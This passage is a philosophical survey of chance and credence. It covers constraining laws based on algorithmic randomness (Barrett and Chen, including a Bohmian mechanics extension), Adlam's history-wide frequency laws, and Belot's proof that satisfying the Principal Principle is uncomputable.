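Humean chance laws lead to a contradiction because they give positive probability to histories in which they would be false. Barrett and Chen argue that these undermining histories are just the maverick ones, with the wrong frequencies or patterns that a simpler law could summarise. If the law is L*, such histories are physically impossible, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Humeans can accept this solution by treating L* as part of the best summary of events.

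In an infinite history, L already gives the maverick sequences a total probability of zero, and L* adds a reason to ignore them. Carl Hoefer had suggested that Humeans should condition on undermining not happening, and L* gives them a justification for doing so. L* also avoids the zero-fit problem. Constraining laws with frequencies of 50% and 70% can't both be true of the same sequence, so a Humean can choose between them without measuring how well each fits.

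For a finite history, the derivation and the New Principle still differ slightly. The law for 2¹⁰⁰ trials excludes strings whose total probability under the fair-coin measure is at most about 2⁻¹⁹⁹. The New Principle would therefore require a person's initial credences to be within 2⁻¹⁹⁹ of the fair coin's probabilities, but the derivation only shows that they are within 2⁻³⁷. The derivation's bound is looser because a person with exchangeable credences may expect a frequency slightly above or below one half. This avoids one complaint about the New Principle, that it requires all reasonable people to agree exactly.

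Constraining laws have problems of their own. The tosses pass every computable test for independence, but the law imposes a condition on all of them together. If chance produces the tosses one at a time, it is hard to see how each toss could help meet this condition, so Barrett and Chen prefer to say that the law constrains the whole history at once. Randomness also has several definitions. Schnorr randomness, for example, allows some sequences that Martin-Löf randomness forbids, and no computation could show which of the two the actual law requires.

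### One initial state, many measurements

The derivation needs a series of trials that a person has no reason to distinguish. The universe had only one initial state, but that state can determine an endless series of results. In the doubling universe, the binary digits of the starting number list the results of every tick. A constraining law could require this number to be Martin-Löf random relative to length. This law would forbid 0.3, 1/3 and every other number whose digits a program can calculate, and it would make the long-run proportion of heads exactly half. A person with exchangeable credences about the ticks would be 50% confident of heads at each one, including the first.

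But the law doesn't make their credences exchangeable. Someone who spreads credence evenly over the square of the starting number can be certain that the number is random and still be 75% confident of heads at the first tick. The long-run frequency can't show this person is wrong, because the first tick happens only once. For features of the initial state that don't resemble anything else, the constraining law therefore gives much less guidance than the Law-to-Credence Principle requires.

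The approach can be extended to Bohmian mechanics. In *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026) replace the usual probability distribution over the particles' initial positions with a constraining law. The arrangement of N particles is a single point in a space of 3N dimensions, and the law requires the actual initial point to be Martin-Löf random relative to the usual distribution.

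Barrett and colleagues explain the idea with an endless row of particles and a random sequence of ones and zeros. Each particle starts in the top half of its wave packet if the matching digit is one, and in the bottom half if it is zero. Magnets then deflect the particles up or down depending on where they started, so the measurement results reproduce the random sequence, and half of them are "up".

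No initial arrangement could guarantee this for every possible series of measurements. A demon who knew exactly where each particle was could tilt each magnet so that every particle went up. The theory therefore covers only computable series of measurements, roughly those a program could specify. The demon's series isn't computable because it depends on exact positions that no program can work out. Barrett and colleagues argue that computable series include every experiment that people can describe, carry out and repeat.

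With this restriction, they prove that a random initial arrangement always produces a series of results that is random relative to the quantum probabilities. If experimenters repeat one measurement on independent particles prepared in the same way, the long-run frequencies are certain to match the quantum probabilities, whereas in the standard theory they match only with probability 1. The proof also covers a single particle whose spin experimenters measure alternately in two perpendicular directions. A person with exchangeable credences about the results of repeated measurements should then have a credence in each result equal to its quantum probability.

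This guarantee applies only to infinite series of results. Any finite series that quantum mechanics allows could be the beginning of a random infinite one, so if the universe contains only finitely many measurements, the law doesn't exclude any of their possible results. The theory also assumes that the universe's wave function is computable. Barrett and colleagues leave open when randomness carries over from the universe to its parts, which matters because experimenters only study parts.

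They suggest that a similar law could replace the Statistical Postulate. It could support ordinary credences about ice cubes and coin tosses, which occur in great numbers. But the Mentaculus also assigns probabilities to events that happen only once in the history of the universe, and it is hard to see how exchangeability could help with those.

### Frequencies fixed over all of history

Adlam (2022), in *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, considers a simpler kind of constraint. A law that gives events of some type an 80% chance of a certain outcome becomes a law that 80% of all such events, across the whole of history, have that outcome. A person who observes these events is like someone drawing balls from a jar without replacement, who knows the proportion of black balls but not the order in which they will be drawn. Adlam argues that chances behave like credences because they are credences;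 seen from outside, the history contains no chance.

This gives a simple explanation of why someone who knows the law should be 80% confident of the outcome. But if the number of events is finite, an outcome that has been rarer than the law requires becomes more likely, as it does on the frequency theory. Adlam acknowledges that the gambler's fallacy would then sometimes be correct reasoning. The effect disappears if the number of events is infinite, but a physical theory could give us good reason to think the number is finite.

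Unlike L*, Adlam's law allows heads and tails to alternate forever. Barrett and Chen raise this objection to a similar proposal by John Roberts. They think a probabilistic law should exclude such a sequence, because anyone who saw it would take it as evidence for a deterministic law. Adlam's approach also can't give a probability to something that happens once. If the universe has only one initial state, the proportion of initial states with a given feature is 0 or 1, so no history could satisfy a law that sets it at 80%.

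### A rule that no computer can obey

Gordon Belot has shown that it may be impossible for anyone like us to obey the Principal Principle, even if it is correct. Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, considers simple worlds whose histories are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. A best system has to be something that we can write down, so he allows only computable probability measures as laws. He then proposes three conditions for any plausible best-system account:

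- Every history that has a chance law is Martin-Löf random relative to that law. Otherwise, someone with enough data would reject the law.
- Every history that a program could generate has some chance law, since the program itself would be a short and complete summary.
- A law like that of a coin with a fixed, computable bias holds in exactly the histories that are random relative to it.

These conditions are consistent with the principle. There are only countably many computable laws, so a person can give each a positive credence and defer to each one. But Belot proves that no program could calculate this person's credences.

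Part of the proof shows that anyone who satisfies the principle must be a very good learner. The first two conditions imply that the law of any history a program could generate gives that history a positive probability. The principle then requires the person to give it a positive credence. Suppose someone starts with a credence of one in a million that the results will alternate forever, and otherwise expects a fair coin. After 20 alternating results, their credence in the pattern is about 51%, and after 30 it is about 99.9%. In the same way, if the actual history is one that a program could generate, the person will eventually become confident of each next result.

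For any given program, the rest of the proof constructs a history that defeats it. At each step, we run the program to get its credence that the next result will be a one. If this is above a cut-off close to 50%, we write a zero, and otherwise we write a one. The program is therefore never confident of the result that comes next. But we generated this history by following a program, so anyone who satisfies the principle would have learned to predict it. For example, one rule sets credence in a one at (ones so far + 1) / (results so far + 2). With a cut-off of exactly 50%, the history that defeats this rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, an obvious pattern that the rule never learns.

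A similar argument uses only Belot's condition about coins. No program can calculate credences that are a mixture of coins with every computable bias, each with positive weight. This seems to affect Barrett and Chen's principle too, because someone has such a mixture if they give positive credence to a constraining law for every computable bias and their credences given each law are exchangeable. A person who is certain of a single computable law doesn't face the problem, because the law's measure supplies their credences.

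Belot thinks an account of rationality shouldn't demand what no computer can do, just as it shouldn't demand that people solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. He considers five ways out:

- We could relax the rules of probability so that they apply only to finite combinations of events. The same proof still works.
- We could allow laws that give some probability to their own falsity, and use the New Principle. This doesn't help either.
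- We could apply the principle only to laws in which the person has some credence. Belot thinks this is too weak, because someone who is certain from birth that a coin is fair would satisfy it and never learn otherwise.
- We could say that fewer histories have chance laws, leaving out those that are too complex. This fits the spirit of the best-system account, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because we could always add a few more histories without making the principle uncomputable.
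- We could replace the principle with a weaker requirement about learning, such as that a person's credences about the next result should approach the chances as evidence accumulates.

Belot's *Unprincipled* (2024) adds a positive result that supports limiting the number of laws. Suppose a single program can calculate the probabilities given by every law on a list, each law gives itself probability 1, and at least one law gives positive probability to every finite string. A person can then satisfy the principle with computable credences by giving the laws credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

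The learning requirement works well for coins. Someone who starts by spreading credence evenly over all possible biases will follow the simple rule that failed on the alternating history. If the history is random relative to a coin with a computable bias, their credence in a one will approach that bias. But they don't satisfy the original principle, because they started with zero credence in every exact bias. Even the weaker learning requirement can't be met by computable credences for every history that a program could generate, because no computable credences can learn all of them.
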